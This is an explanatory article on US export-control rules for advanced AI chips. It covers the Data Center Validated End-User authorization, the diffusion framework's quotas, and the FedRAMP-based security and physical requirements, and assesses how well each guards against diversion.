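# Security Requirements in US Data-Center Validated End-User Authorizations

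## Export licenses for AI chips and the validated end-user system

Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) authorization is a standing permission under US export law that lets an overseas data center receive advanced AI chips without a separate license for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, created it in October 2024 and made it conditional on security. Three months later, BIS turned the conditions into 19 numbered paragraphs on buildings, networks, staff, owners, customers and reporting, as part of a much larger rule on the spread of AI. In May 2025, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the larger rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed that rule.

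### Export licenses and AI chips

An export license is government permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. Most goods leave the United States without one. BIS lists the items that may need a license, and its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which destinations, recipients and uses trigger the requirement. The EAR also cover shipments from one foreign country to another ("reexports") and handovers within a single foreign country ("transfers"). They apply to many chips that never enter the United States, because a chip made abroad can fall under the EAR if it was produced with US technology or in a factory that depends on US technology. The US government can therefore regulate a processor that a Taiwanese plant ships straight to Malaysia.

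BIS decides license applications together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and the outcome depends heavily on whether it has set a presumption of approval or of denial for the destination. Under a presumption of approval, an applicant can expect a license unless the review finds a problem, while under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade the agencies to grant a license they would otherwise be expected to refuse.

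Two entries on the control list, 3A090.a and 4A090.a, set the performance limits that define advanced AI chips and the computers containing them. BIS imposed license requirements on chips of this class in October 2022, with China as the main target. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that adversaries wanted the chips to train AI for military planning, electronic warfare, signals intelligence and mass surveillance, and that advanced models could make cyberweapons or chemical and biological weapons easier to develop. In October 2023 BIS extended the requirement to more destinations, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (the "countries of concern", which include China, Russia and Iran) now also needed a license for these chips, even for delivery elsewhere.

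### How diversion happens

Diversion is the transfer of a controlled item, or of its use, to a party or purpose that the license did not allow. In the simplest case, a buyer in a permitted country resells the chips, perhaps through several intermediaries, until they reach someone BIS would have refused.

A shell buyer deceives the exporter from the start. Its paperwork hides its real owner, so the exporter believes it is dealing with an ordinary Southeast Asian firm when the money and orders come from China. The 2023 headquarters test gives barred companies a strong reason to use shell buyers, because a foreign subsidiary that declared its parent honestly would also need a license.

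With remote access, a customer in a country of concern rents time over a network on chips that stay in the data center to which the exporter lawfully sent them, so no smuggling is involved. The customer can train a model on the chips much as if it owned them. In announcing its November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) wrote that it was aligning protections on remote access with the existing controls on physical shipment, which suggests that the two had not matched before.

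It is hard to tell from official documents how common each route is. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS identified Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It required licenses for advanced chips going there, but exempted US-headquartered companies whose suppliers meet reporting requirements.

An ordinary license offers weak protection against diversion, because officials examine a single transaction before it happens, and diversion depends mostly on what the recipient does afterwards.

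### Vetting the recipient in place of the shipment

BIS already had a program built around the recipient, the VEU system, which it began in 2007 for companies operating in China and India. Officials vetted a company once and listed the items it could receive. According to BIS's *Validated End-User Program* page, any supplier with an order for a listed item could then ship it immediately. Most members were industrial companies. The listings included AMD's Chinese subsidiaries, which could receive chip-design technology, and the depots in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuxi and Wuhan that Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, used to support its customers.

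In return for this convenience, the recipient had to accept scrutiny and limits on its use of the goods. An interagency committee reviewed its record on export controls, its capacity to comply, its ties to foreign companies and its willingness to admit US inspectors. Before the first shipment, the recipient had to certify how it would use the goods. It could consume them or use them at its own facility or one it effectively controlled, but could transfer them only as BIS authorized. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) limited the goods to civil uses. By 2024, BIS still applied that limit to recipients in China, but recipients in India could also use the goods for military purposes. Recipients had to report material changes in their circumstances, and BIS could revise, suspend or revoke their status.

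A company that BIS refused validated end-user status was legally no worse off, since its suppliers could still apply for ordinary licenses. But if a company lost the status, every supplier relying on it would immediately have to return to individual licenses. That risk gave BIS leverage over the recipient's later conduct that a license for a single shipment does not provide.

### Data Center VEU, October 2024

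On October 2, 2024, BIS extended the validated end-user (VEU) program to data centers. The existing program continued as "General VEU." Data Center VEU was open to facilities in any destination where advanced AI chips already required a license, except arms-embargoed countries such as China. It covered nearly everything on the control list that a data center needs, including chips and networking equipment, but no military items.

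BIS asked for more than it had under the old program. Applicants had to describe their customers, networks and security in detail, and BIS invited the host country's government to give the US government assurances about safe use. After delivery, the recipient could move the chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites. Reports to BIS were due twice a year. BIS set the exact conditions in each company's approval letter and said it would tailor them to the risk, so prospective applicants had examples of possible conditions but no fixed list.

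### The diffusion framework, January 2025

BIS introduced the fixed list in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it released on January 13, a week before the Biden administration left office, and published on January 15. This "diffusion framework" covered much more than data-center security. Until then, companies in most of the world had been able to buy advanced AI chips without a license. The regulatory text, also available as BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), required a license for every destination and treated three groups of countries differently.

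The partner countries were 18 close allies: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS put the United States on the same list. Companies with both their operations and their headquarters in these places could keep buying without a license or a ceiling on purchases once they had signed a one-time certification about use and resale.

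For the countries of concern, BIS kept its presumption of denial, which also applied to their companies abroad.

Everyone else, from Poland and Switzerland to India and the Gulf states, fell in between. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country had received its allocation for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse further ones. BIS measured the allocation in total processing performance (TPP), a figure for a chip's computing power that officials can add up across a whole data center or country. The formula, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives it, is

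TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, for the paired multiplication and addition that makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip of the time, manages about 495 trillion such pairs a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,800.

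The default allocation was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. Governments that gave the US government security assurances could receive up to double that amount. BIS counted computing power, not chips, so a country that bought faster processors would reach its cap with fewer of them. Under a separate exception, small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s, did not count against the country's total.

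BIS also controlled exports of the most advanced AI models. It required a license to export model weights, the learned parameters of a trained model, if developers had kept them private and had used at least 10^26 computational operations in training. This is why some of the conditions for data centers cover the storage of models as well as the custody of chips.

### Universal and National VEUs

A company that wanted more chips than a country allocation would allow could seek VEU status. BIS split Data Center VEU into two classes. In both, the applicant was the owner of the chips, and if a different company operated them, that company needed its own authorization. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS acknowledged that one party may own a data center, another guard it and a third own the computers inside. An applicant that could not vouch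 for everything itself had to name the other parties and might have to obtain written assurances from them.

Universal VEU status was open to companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. One authorization let the holder build data centers anywhere outside the countries of concern, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. BIS did not cap the holder's total computing power, but at least 75 percent of it had to stay in the United States and partner countries, and no other single country could host more than 7 percent. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

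National VEU status was open to companies from anywhere except the countries of concern, and each authorization covered one country. BIS promised Universal applicants that it would ask for nothing beyond its published conditions, but reserved the right to add requirements for National applicants according to the risks of the location. The text is inconsistent on the role of the host government. One provision makes an arrangement between the host and US governments a condition of eligibility for applicants from outside the partner countries, while another only allows BIS to seek assurances before granting the status.

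National VEUs also had quotas, which rose each quarter until 2027. The H100 figures below follow from the TPP formula.

| Period | Quota per company, per country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
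| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Each figure is the cumulative total a company could have installed by that quarter, excluding chips that broke or that the company resold. These installations did not count against the host country's allocation. From the second quarter of 2025, a single National VEU could hold more computing power than its host country's entire default allocation for three years, and by 2027 it could hold more than six times as much. A company in India, for example, that wanted to build at the largest scale had a strong reason to accept the security conditions, because the alternative was a share of the country's 50,000 chips.

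Those conditions are in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR ("Supplement 10"). They applied to both classes, except for a few paragraphs that applied to only one. Most of the framework required compliance from May 15, 2025, but BIS allowed until January 15, 2026 for the three paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel.

### Conditions against diversion and conditions on operations

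Officials gave several reasons for the framework. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) cited the risk of diversion and the safe storage of advanced models. In the same release, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training leading models in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added the hope that "the world's AI runs on American rails." A condition may serve one of these aims but not another, so it helps to sort conditions by what they do.

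A diversion condition keeps chips, or the computing power they supply, from barred parties, meaning companies and agencies from the countries of concern and persons on US blacklists such as the Commerce Department's Entity List. An operating condition governs how the recipient runs its business, whoever its customers are.

A condition guards against diversion if breaking it, with nothing else going wrong, would give a barred party chips or computing power, or an open route to them. It is an operating condition if breaking it would only mean that the recipient runs its affairs in a way Washington would not choose. In the licensing of gun dealers, a ban on sales to convicted felons is of the first kind and a rule on opening hours is of the second. A duty to lock the stockroom at night has something of both, and its classification depends on how likely felons are to get guns through burglary.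 An operating condition may have a good purpose, but it needs a justification other than preventing diversion.

### Timeline

- 2007: BIS begins the VEU program for China and India.
- October 2022: BIS imposes license requirements on advanced AI chips, aimed mainly at China.
- October 2023: BIS extends them to more destinations and to companies headquartered in countries of concern, wherever they operate.
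- October 2, 2024: BIS creates Data Center VEU.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the diffusion framework, including Supplement 10.
- May 2025: Shortly before the compliance date, BIS tells its officers not to enforce the framework, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.
- August 2026: Supplement 10 is still on the books, under the heading Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*.
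- November 19, 2026: BIS repeals most of the framework and begins to control remote access, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

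## The October 2024 data-center authorization

Data centers in Egypt, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam were among those that could apply for Data Center VEU status, according to King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024), a law firm's note to clients. BIS issued the rule as final, without a round of public comment, and said in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) that more regulation and guidance would follow.

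BIS estimated in the Federal Register that it would receive only ten applications. It allowed 29.4 minutes of paperwork for each, a figure carried over from its ordinary license filings that does not reflect the documents this rule required.

### Filing the request

An applicant began by asking BIS for an "advisory opinion", as companies already did to learn how export rules applied to their plans. The data center could file for itself, or a chip supplier could file on its behalf. In its *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, which it wrote for the older program and later amended to mention data centers, BIS encouraged companies to send a draft first. BIS would comment on the draft and, if asked, pass it to the other reviewing agencies, so an applicant could find out what officials wanted before formally applying.

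BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what the request had to contain. Part A applied to every VEU applicant, including those in the older program. It covered the company's addresses, ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, the items it wanted, and how it planned to use them. Someone with authority to bind the company also had to sign a statement accepting the limits on use and agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials.

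Part B was new and applied only to data centers. It required the applicant to describe:

- the controlled items the data center needed, and why it needed them;
- its ties to governments and militaries, and to companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, two Commerce Department blacklists;
- physical and "logical" security at each site, where logical security means control over who can log in to the systems;
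- the rules on which employees could enter the data center or log in;
- current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented disclosure;
- an information security plan covering cybersecurity, logging and monitoring, personnel security and the handling of incidents, and, for cloud companies, how they identified tenants and managed their access;
- a technology control plan stating how much computing power each end use required;
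- the design of the network, and the companies providing services to it;
- a supply-chain plan to keep out Chinese-made equipment and Chinese vendors;
- export-control training and compliance procedures.

Most of these documents describe the company and its buildings, but the technology control plan describes demand for the chips, which makes it one of the more useful items for spotting diversion in advance. If an applicant asked for 20,000 chips and its plan accounted for only 6,000, for weather forecasting and a local-language model, officials could ask about the other 14,000 before any chip shipped. The customer list works in a similar way, though the request for *potential* customers meant that applicants had to give a foreign government their sales prospects before getting anything in return.

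The supply-chain plan is less closely related to diversion. A Chinese-made network switch might give someone in China access to the systems, but the regulation covers all equipment, including Chinese-made cooling pumps, which are very unlikely to do so.

BIS also described this requirement in two ways. The preamble, the explanation printed ahead of the regulation, referred to keeping out "prohibited" technology and vendors, while the regulation named the People's Republic of China. An applicant who relied on the preamble would have looked for a list of prohibited vendors, which BIS did not supply, and might have concluded that a Chinese company on no US blacklist was acceptable. The regulation, which is binding, excluded vendors by nationality. Both versions reached the industry. King & Spalding told its clients about Chinese equipment, while Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated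 End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) repeated the wording about prohibited vendors.

In other places, BIS asked for more in the preamble than in the regulation. It wrote in the preamble that the cybersecurity plan should include compliance with "relevant NIST standards" (those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology), and it asked about ties to companies on three Treasury Department sanctions lists. BIS had kept the right to request additional information, so it could have asked for these details anyway, but a company working only from the regulation would have submitted an incomplete application.

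### Review by four departments

The request went to the End-User Review Committee, which includes the Departments of Commerce (the chair), State, Defense and Energy. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee needed a unanimous vote to admit a company but only a majority to remove one. A department that disagreed with the result could appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a more senior interagency body.

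The committee had 30 calendar days to decide after its members received a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. The deadline did little to guarantee a quick decision, because the committee had ten sets of documents to examine and there was no published test of how detailed they had to be.

Members considered the applicant's compliance record and foreign ties, as in the older program, along with its plans for future technology and whether officials should visit before approving it. They also considered its ability to prevent "both the misuse and diversion of computing resources". The inclusion of misuse shows that BIS was already thinking about remote access as well as smuggling, since a customer can misuse computing resources without removing any chips from the building.

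### Assurances from the host government

The committee also looked at the host country, including its export controls and its support for multilateral export-control agreements. It is less clear whether the host government had to give assurances of its own. BIS wrote in the preamble that the applicant's national government "will need to engage the Commerce and State Departments" to give assurances about safe and secure use. In its press release two days earlier, BIS had said only that the program "may include" such assurances, and the regulation does not mention them. King & Spalding told clients that the host country must provide them, and a cautious applicant would have assumed the same.

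On that reading, a company with excellent security could still fail to qualify because its government was slow or unwilling to make commitments to Washington about a private business. BIS published no model text for these commitments and did not explain what would count as adequate.

Assurances from a host government are still worth seeking, because US officials cannot easily inspect a building in another country if its government objects, and they depend on local police and customs officers to stop a reseller. But an assurance is a promise about future conduct, so BIS would also have needed a way to detect missing chips.

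### The approval letter

If the committee approved the request, BIS would send the company a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions attached. BIS would also add the company's name and locations to a public list in the EAR, where suppliers could check them. The law firm Nixon Peabody wrote that the letter alone could be enough before BIS updated the list, and that BIS had confirmed this in a recent case.

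In the preamble, BIS gave five examples of what it might ask a company to promise, depending on the risk:

1. to put physical and logical security requirements in place;
2. to deny access to individuals working for entities or countries of concern;
3. to keep out anyone employed by, or acting for, a company or organization on the Entity List;
4. to allow US officials to inspect the site as necessary to check compliance;
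5. not to provide computing power "above prohibited thresholds" to entities or countries of concern.

The bans on access and the limit on computing power guard directly against diversion. Inspections help enforce the other promises. The value of the general security requirement depends on what BIS wrote into it.

The limit on computing power is the loosest of the five. BIS gave no figure for the threshold, and the word "above" implies that a data center could sell some computing time to a Chinese customer. The amount would depend on the letter, so two data centers in the same city could have had different limits.

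BIS did not define "countries of concern" in the rule. The nearest phrase in the preamble, "destinations of concern", covers country groups that include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS almost certainly did not intend to stop an Emirati data center from serving Emirati customers, so it would have had to name the countries in the letter.

In its security requirements, BIS also set no technical standards for locks, cameras, encryption or background checks. The applicant described its protections, officials could ask for more, and the letter recorded the outcome.

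With about ten applicants expected, setting requirements case by case was a reasonable way to begin. A small facility running weather models does not need the same defenses as one that stores a leading AI company's models, and officials could learn from the early cases before writing general rules. However, applicants could not know how much they would have to spend on a facility until they had negotiated the letter. BIS described data centers committed to "the highest security standards", but nobody without access to the letters could have checked what those standards were.

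Some limits applied to every holder, whatever its letter contained. A holder could not use the chips for any activity restricted under Part 744 of the EAR, which covers weapons development, military uses in certain countries and dealings with blacklisted parties. It also had to use them at its "own facility", whereas companies in the older program could also use a facility they effectively controlled. The narrower wording left unclear how the rule applied to a company that owns its servers but rents the space that houses them. BIS partly resolved this in January 2025 by clarifying that the owner of the chips should apply.

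### Reports and inspections

As in the older program, suppliers needed the recipient's certification before the first shipment. They also had to notify the data center in writing of what they were sending under the authorization. Companies shipping from outside the United States reported the quantity and value of their deliveries to BIS twice a year. BIS wrote in the preamble that it also expected these reports to name any intermediaries that handled the goods, but it did not include this in the regulation. The omission matters because the handoff to an intermediary is one of the easier points at which chips can go missing.

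The data center filed its own reports, one due on July 15 covering January through June and one due on January 15 covering July through December of the previous year. The regulation lists four entries, though BIS could adjust them in the letter.

| Entry in the data center's report | What BIS could learn from it | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Current inventory of items received | Whether the total matches what suppliers say they delivered | A false count, until an inspector visits |
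| Dates of receipt, and who received the items | Whether deliveries reached the approved company | A handover after delivery |
| How the data center is using its computing power | Whether use matches the technology control plan | Work that a customer has misdescribed to the operator |
| Current customers, and how each uses the computing power | Unfamiliar names, or a small firm using far more than its business would explain | The real owner of a shell company |

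The customer-reporting requirement in the last row is the most valuable and the easiest to evade. BIS asked for a list of customers and a description of what they were doing, but it did not ask who owned them, and it set no unit for measuring their use. An operator could arguably have met the requirement by writing "AI research" beside each customer's name.

The reports could also come too late. A customer that began renting chips on January 2 would first appear in the report due on July 15, more than six months later. BIS wrote in the diffusion framework that training an advanced model takes several months or more, so a barred customer could have finished a training run before the company had to report that customer. The regulation partly addressed this delay by treating the information in an application as a continuing statement of fact and requiring the company to report any material change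 promptly. The application included a customer list, so a large new customer might well have counted as a material change, but BIS did not say so.

On-site reviews allowed officials to check this paperwork. In its FAQs, BIS compared them to the end-use checks that US officials already carry out at sites receiving goods under individual licenses. An inspector can count the servers in a room and compare the number with the reported inventory. But the servers look the same whoever is renting them, so to check remote access, an inspector would need the data center's records of who had logged in and what they had run. The logging plan in the application helps ensure that those records exist. VEU status had no expiry date, so reports and inspections were the main regular occasions for officials to reconsider an approved company.

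### From individual letters to a published list

In 2024, a company disclosed its security arrangements and then learned its conditions. From January 2025, the diffusion framework let companies read the 19 paragraphs of Supplement No. 10, including fixed technical standards and detailed rules for accounting for chips, before deciding whether to apply. Universal applicants then had to certify that they would follow them. This made costs easier to predict and gave companies in the same class a common minimum, but it left BIS less room to relax requirements for small, low-risk sites. Applicants still had to submit the disclosures in Supplement No. 8, as in 2024, and BIS could still add requirements for National VEUs. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* also allows, in its opening paragraph, a company without a record of meeting security standards to offer a "credible plan" for doing so, and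 officials would have had to judge each plan's credibility case by case.

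## Facility and cybersecurity standards

BIS put its technical standards in two of the 19 paragraphs of Supplement 10. Paragraph 14 covers the security of chips and data, and paragraph 15 covers cybersecurity for AI. Every VEU had to certify that it would meet both, and had a year, until January 2026, to comply. The same standards applied to some companies that never sought VEU status. The law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) that a company in a partner country could receive controlled model weights without a license only if it stored them in a facility that met the standards.

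### FedRAMP High as the baseline

Paragraph 14 starts from NIST 800-53, a catalog of security measures that NIST, the federal standards institute, publishes mainly for US agencies. Each measure, called a control, has a code. The letters in PE-3, for example, stand for physical and environmental protection, and PE-3(3) is an addition to that control. The current catalog contains 1,014 active controls and additions, according to FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, and few organizations would apply them all.

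BIS required security "consistent with" FedRAMP High. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks cloud services that US agencies want to use, and until 2026 it graded them Low, Moderate or High. High was for services holding the government's most sensitive unclassified data. According to Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud services, a company that chooses High is in effect stating that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be catastrophic. FedRAMP has since defined a catastrophic effect as, at a minimum, one likely to degrade a service severely for more than 24 hours or to expose most of the federal data stored in it.

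FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* listed 410 controls for the High baseline, 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low. Some of the High controls are directly relevant to diversion. An operator at this level checks everyone who enters, escorts visitors, monitors the machine rooms separately from the building, and records equipment going in and out. It also maintains an automated inventory that flags unauthorized hardware. A manager who wanted to secretly sell 200 servers would have to falsify several sets of records.

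Other High controls, such as emergency lighting, fire suppression, backup power and sensors that detect water near the computers, are sensible in a data center but have nothing to do with who gets the chips. They apply because BIS adopted a complete federal standard instead of selecting the parts it needed for export control.

BIS also told operators to rate advanced model weights, and proprietary techniques for training advanced AI, as "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability under FIPS 199, the federal rating system. The confidentiality rating helps keep foreign intelligence services from obtaining models, while the availability rating protects a model's owner from losing access to it, which is a matter between the owner and its data center.

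The baseline does little against remote access by a paying customer. If a Chinese company rents chips through a shell company in Singapore, it logs in with a valid account, so the access controls let it in. Only checks on the customer's identity and ownership would reveal the Chinese company behind the account.

Requiring FedRAMP certification was impractical because FedRAMP serves US agencies and now limits its top class to services that an agency sponsors. A data center in Malaysia with no US government customers could not get certified even if it met every control. BIS therefore asked for compliance "in a fashion certified as appropriate" but did not explain who would decide what was appropriate.

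### The nine added controls

BIS added nine controls to the baseline. The table compares each with what High already required.

| Control | What BIS added | What High already required |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Access to systems according to each person's role | Role-based or similar rules for administrators' accounts |
| AT-2(1) | Exercises that simulate incidents, as part of general staff training | General training, including on insider threats |
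| CA-8(3) | Attempts to get past the physical controls at entrances | Independent penetration tests and simulated attacks on the organization's systems |
| CM-7(4) | A list of banned programs, with all others allowed | A list of approved programs, with all others blocked |
| CM-11(2) | Software installation only by users with explicit privileged status | A policy on what users may install |
| IR-4(14) | A security operations center, which watches for and responds to attacks | An incident-handling process and a response team |
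| PE-3(3) | Guards at chosen entrances 24 hours a day, seven days a week | Identity checks at entrances, alarms and surveillance equipment |
| PM-3 | Security spending in the organization's capital planning | A budget for securing the assessed system |
| PS-7 | Personnel rules for outside contractors, with notice when their staff leave | The same control |

Adding PS-7 was redundant because every FedRAMP baseline already includes it, as myctrl.tools' *PS-7 External Personnel Security* shows. BIS therefore added eight new controls, for a total of 418.

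CM-7(4) is odder because it requires a list of banned programs, which is weaker than the list of approved programs that High already required. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* describes both approaches. A list of banned programs lets in any malware that nobody has yet thought to ban, which a list of approved programs would keep out. An operator cannot follow both policies on the same machine. An assessor would probably have accepted the stricter policy as satisfying both, but that would have been a generous reading, since the rule required each one.

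The added physical controls do more to improve security. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)* includes simulated attacks in the High baseline but leaves out CA-8(3), under which testers try to get into the building. This test is useful for a building full of valuable chips, where an intruder who talks their way in may be a greater danger than a hacker. PE-3(3) also protects against intruders by requiring guards.

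The additions on staff and systems mostly extend existing practice. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* already requires High operators to restrict administrators' accounts by role or a similar scheme, and the added AC-3(7) applies such restrictions to access in general. FedRAMP's *Awareness and Training (AT)* requires High operators to teach staff to recognize insider threats and attempts to trick them, and the added AT-2(1) requires rehearsals. The security operations center is a larger commitment because it needs permanent staff. FedRAMP's *Incident Response (IR)* already requires High operators to have a response team that can deploy to a given location within a set time, but that team can have other jobs between incidents.

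CM-11(2) is easy to apply to an operator's employees but hard to apply to its customers, because companies that rent AI chips constantly install their own software on them. An operator could satisfy the control's wording by giving every customer privileged status on the machines that customer rents, but this would achieve very little.

NIST leaves blanks in many controls for organizations to fill in. CA-8(3), for instance, does not specify how often to test a facility's entrances or whether to announce the tests. FedRAMP had no reason to fill in the blanks in controls outside its baselines, and BIS did not fill them in either. Nothing in Supplement 10 would have clearly ruled out an operator's proposal to run one announced test every three years.

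The selection also left out controls that seem better suited to preventing diversion. FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* includes PE-3(2), which covers checking people and vehicles at the perimeter for equipment leaving the site, and PE-20, which covers tracking the location of equipment inside it. In the configuration management family, CM-8(8) covers automatically tracking components by geographic location. None of the three is in the High baseline, and BIS added none of them. BIS relied on chip reports and inspections to prevent diversion, but those depend largely on the company's own records.

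### The yearly outside assessment

Each year, the VEU had to obtain an attestation from a third-party assessment organization (3PAO) that the VEU met the NIST requirements, and make the attestation available to BIS. The 3PAO needed accreditation and recognition from FedRAMP, and had to have already completed the certification of a cloud provider at the High level.

The attestation gave BIS expertise that it lacked, because export-control officers are not trained to judge whether a network isolates its customers properly. It also meant that someone whose professional standing was at stake would visit every year, whereas BIS might take several years to inspect a site in person.

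However, the attestation covered only the NIST controls. No outside assessor checked the plans against seizure and tampering, the building rules or any of paragraph 15. For these, BIS depended on the company's certification and duty to report failures, and on BIS's own audits. So the rules BIS had written specifically for chips and AI models received less regular scrutiny than the general NIST controls.

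The operator would also presumably choose and pay its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. FedRAMP has the same arrangement, but the agency using the service also reviews the evidence, and it has a direct interest in the result because its own data is at risk. BIS would have had to do that review for every VEU.

### What happened to the High label in 2026

In paragraph 14, BIS relied on a FedRAMP label that FedRAMP replaced in 2026. Under the Consolidated Rules that FedRAMP launched in June, High became Class D, Moderate became Class C and Low became Class B. Class A is a new entry level. A service now receives a FedRAMP "certification" instead of an "authorization" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). Early adoption of the new rules began on July 4, 2026, and they become mandatory on January 1, 2027 (FedScoop, 2026). FedRAMP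 will show the old names in parentheses until the end of 2026 (MAD Security, *FedRAMP's Biggest Terminology Change in Years*).

The change affects what the grades mean as well as their names. FedRAMP says the classes indicate how much information a company supplies for assessment, not how secure its product is, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as levels of security that the service provides. FedRAMP's definition makes sense for a US agency, which can read the information and decide for itself, but BIS wanted the grade to mean that a building was secure.

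FedRAMP also announced in *What's Changing in 2026* that it had removed most of the values it used to set within the NIST controls and would let companies choose their own. It now expects a certain grade of federally approved encryption only for sensitive data, and no longer assumes that all its customers' data is sensitive. FedRAMP will accept no new certifications under the existing system after June 11, 2027, but current ones remain valid until at least the end of 2028. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D of the replacement system, 20x, in late 2026 and offer that class formally in early 2027.

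BIS did not specify which version of FedRAMP High it meant. Supplement 10 still used the old name in August 2026, and by then a company trying to comply would have had to ask whether to follow the detailed requirements of January 2025 or the looser ones that replaced them. BIS could have avoided the question by naming an edition, but that would have tied companies to a standard that would eventually go out of date.

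### Threat analysis, seizure and tampering

The rest of paragraph 14 is about protecting the site. Operators had to plan for "defense in depth", which means several layers of protection, so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. The plan had to include four kinds of analysis:

- threat: who might want to steal or damage something, and whether they have the means and the opportunity;
- vulnerability: which weaknesses they could exploit;
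- probability: how likely an attack is;
- consequence: how much it would cost.

Suppose an operator worries that a night-shift technician will steal a server and sell it to a broker. The threat is the technician, who has a pass and may have debts. The vulnerability is a loading dock that nobody watches after midnight. If the operator estimates a one-in-50 chance of such a theft each year, and the server cost $300,000, the expected loss is $6,000 a year, which is too little to justify hiring a night guard.

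The US government would weigh the risk differently from an operator, because it cares where a server goes, regardless of what the owner paid for it. BIS suggested measuring consequences by "cost in dollars, resources, programmatic effect/mission impact", which allows an operator to count only its own losses. BIS could have been clearer by telling operators to assume that any stolen chip reaches a barred party. The exercise still helps operators find weaknesses such as an unwatched loading dock, and the outside attestation and the guard requirement meant that they could not rely on cost-benefit reasoning alone.

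BIS also required procedures to "address and prevent" the seizure of chips, without stating who might seize them. It could be a criminal gang, a creditor with a court order or the host government. A company can plan for a gang, but it cannot lawfully resist a court and would be unwise to resist an army. In those cases, it could at most erase sensitive data, shut the machines down and tell BIS. Commitments from the host government would offer better protection against official seizure, which is one reason to seek them.

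The operator needed both software and hardware mechanisms to "detect and defeat" tampering. Possible measures include seals that show when someone has opened a case, and chips that will not start with altered software. This requirement goes beyond High, which does not include NIST's control on physical tampering. It matters for diversion because a thief may have to alter a machine to remove it unnoticed, and inspectors can learn little from a server with modified reporting software.

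### Rules for the building

Paragraph 14 ends with three requirements for every VEU data center, whether it trained leading models or ran weather forecasts.

BIS first cited passages 3-4.4.1, 3-4.6.10 and 3-4.17.3 of Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05, a Defense Department manual for designing the secure rooms in which officials handle the most closely guarded intelligence. Because BIS cited only these passages, companies did not have to build an entire data center to the manual's standard. BIS did not reproduce the text or name an edition, so an operator had to find the right version and apply an American military construction manual to a commercial building abroad.

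It also banned windows from "server core areas", a term it did not define. Windows give intruders a way in and let outsiders see the equipment. Most purpose-built data centers have no windows around their servers, so the rule would mainly have affected companies converting offices or older industrial buildings.

Finally, each site needed either a guard patrol around the clock or a perimeter intrusion detection system, such as sensors on fences and walls, "with a 15-minute response time". An operator that chose sensors could do without the patrol but would still need guards at entrances day and night, because PE-3(3), one of the nine added controls, required them.

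It is unclear whether the 15-minute response time applied to patrols as well as sensors, or whether responders had to be the company's own guards or could be nearby police. A prepared crew could probably load several servers into a van in 15 minutes, so a response within that time offers real protection only if the doors and walls delay the crew for most of it.

These physical security requirements prevent diversion only in the narrow sense that they make chips harder to steal. Their effect depends on how often barred parties get chips through burglary. Officials worry most about resale, shell companies and remote access, in which an owner voluntarily provides the chips or access to them.

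### Security guidance for AI systems

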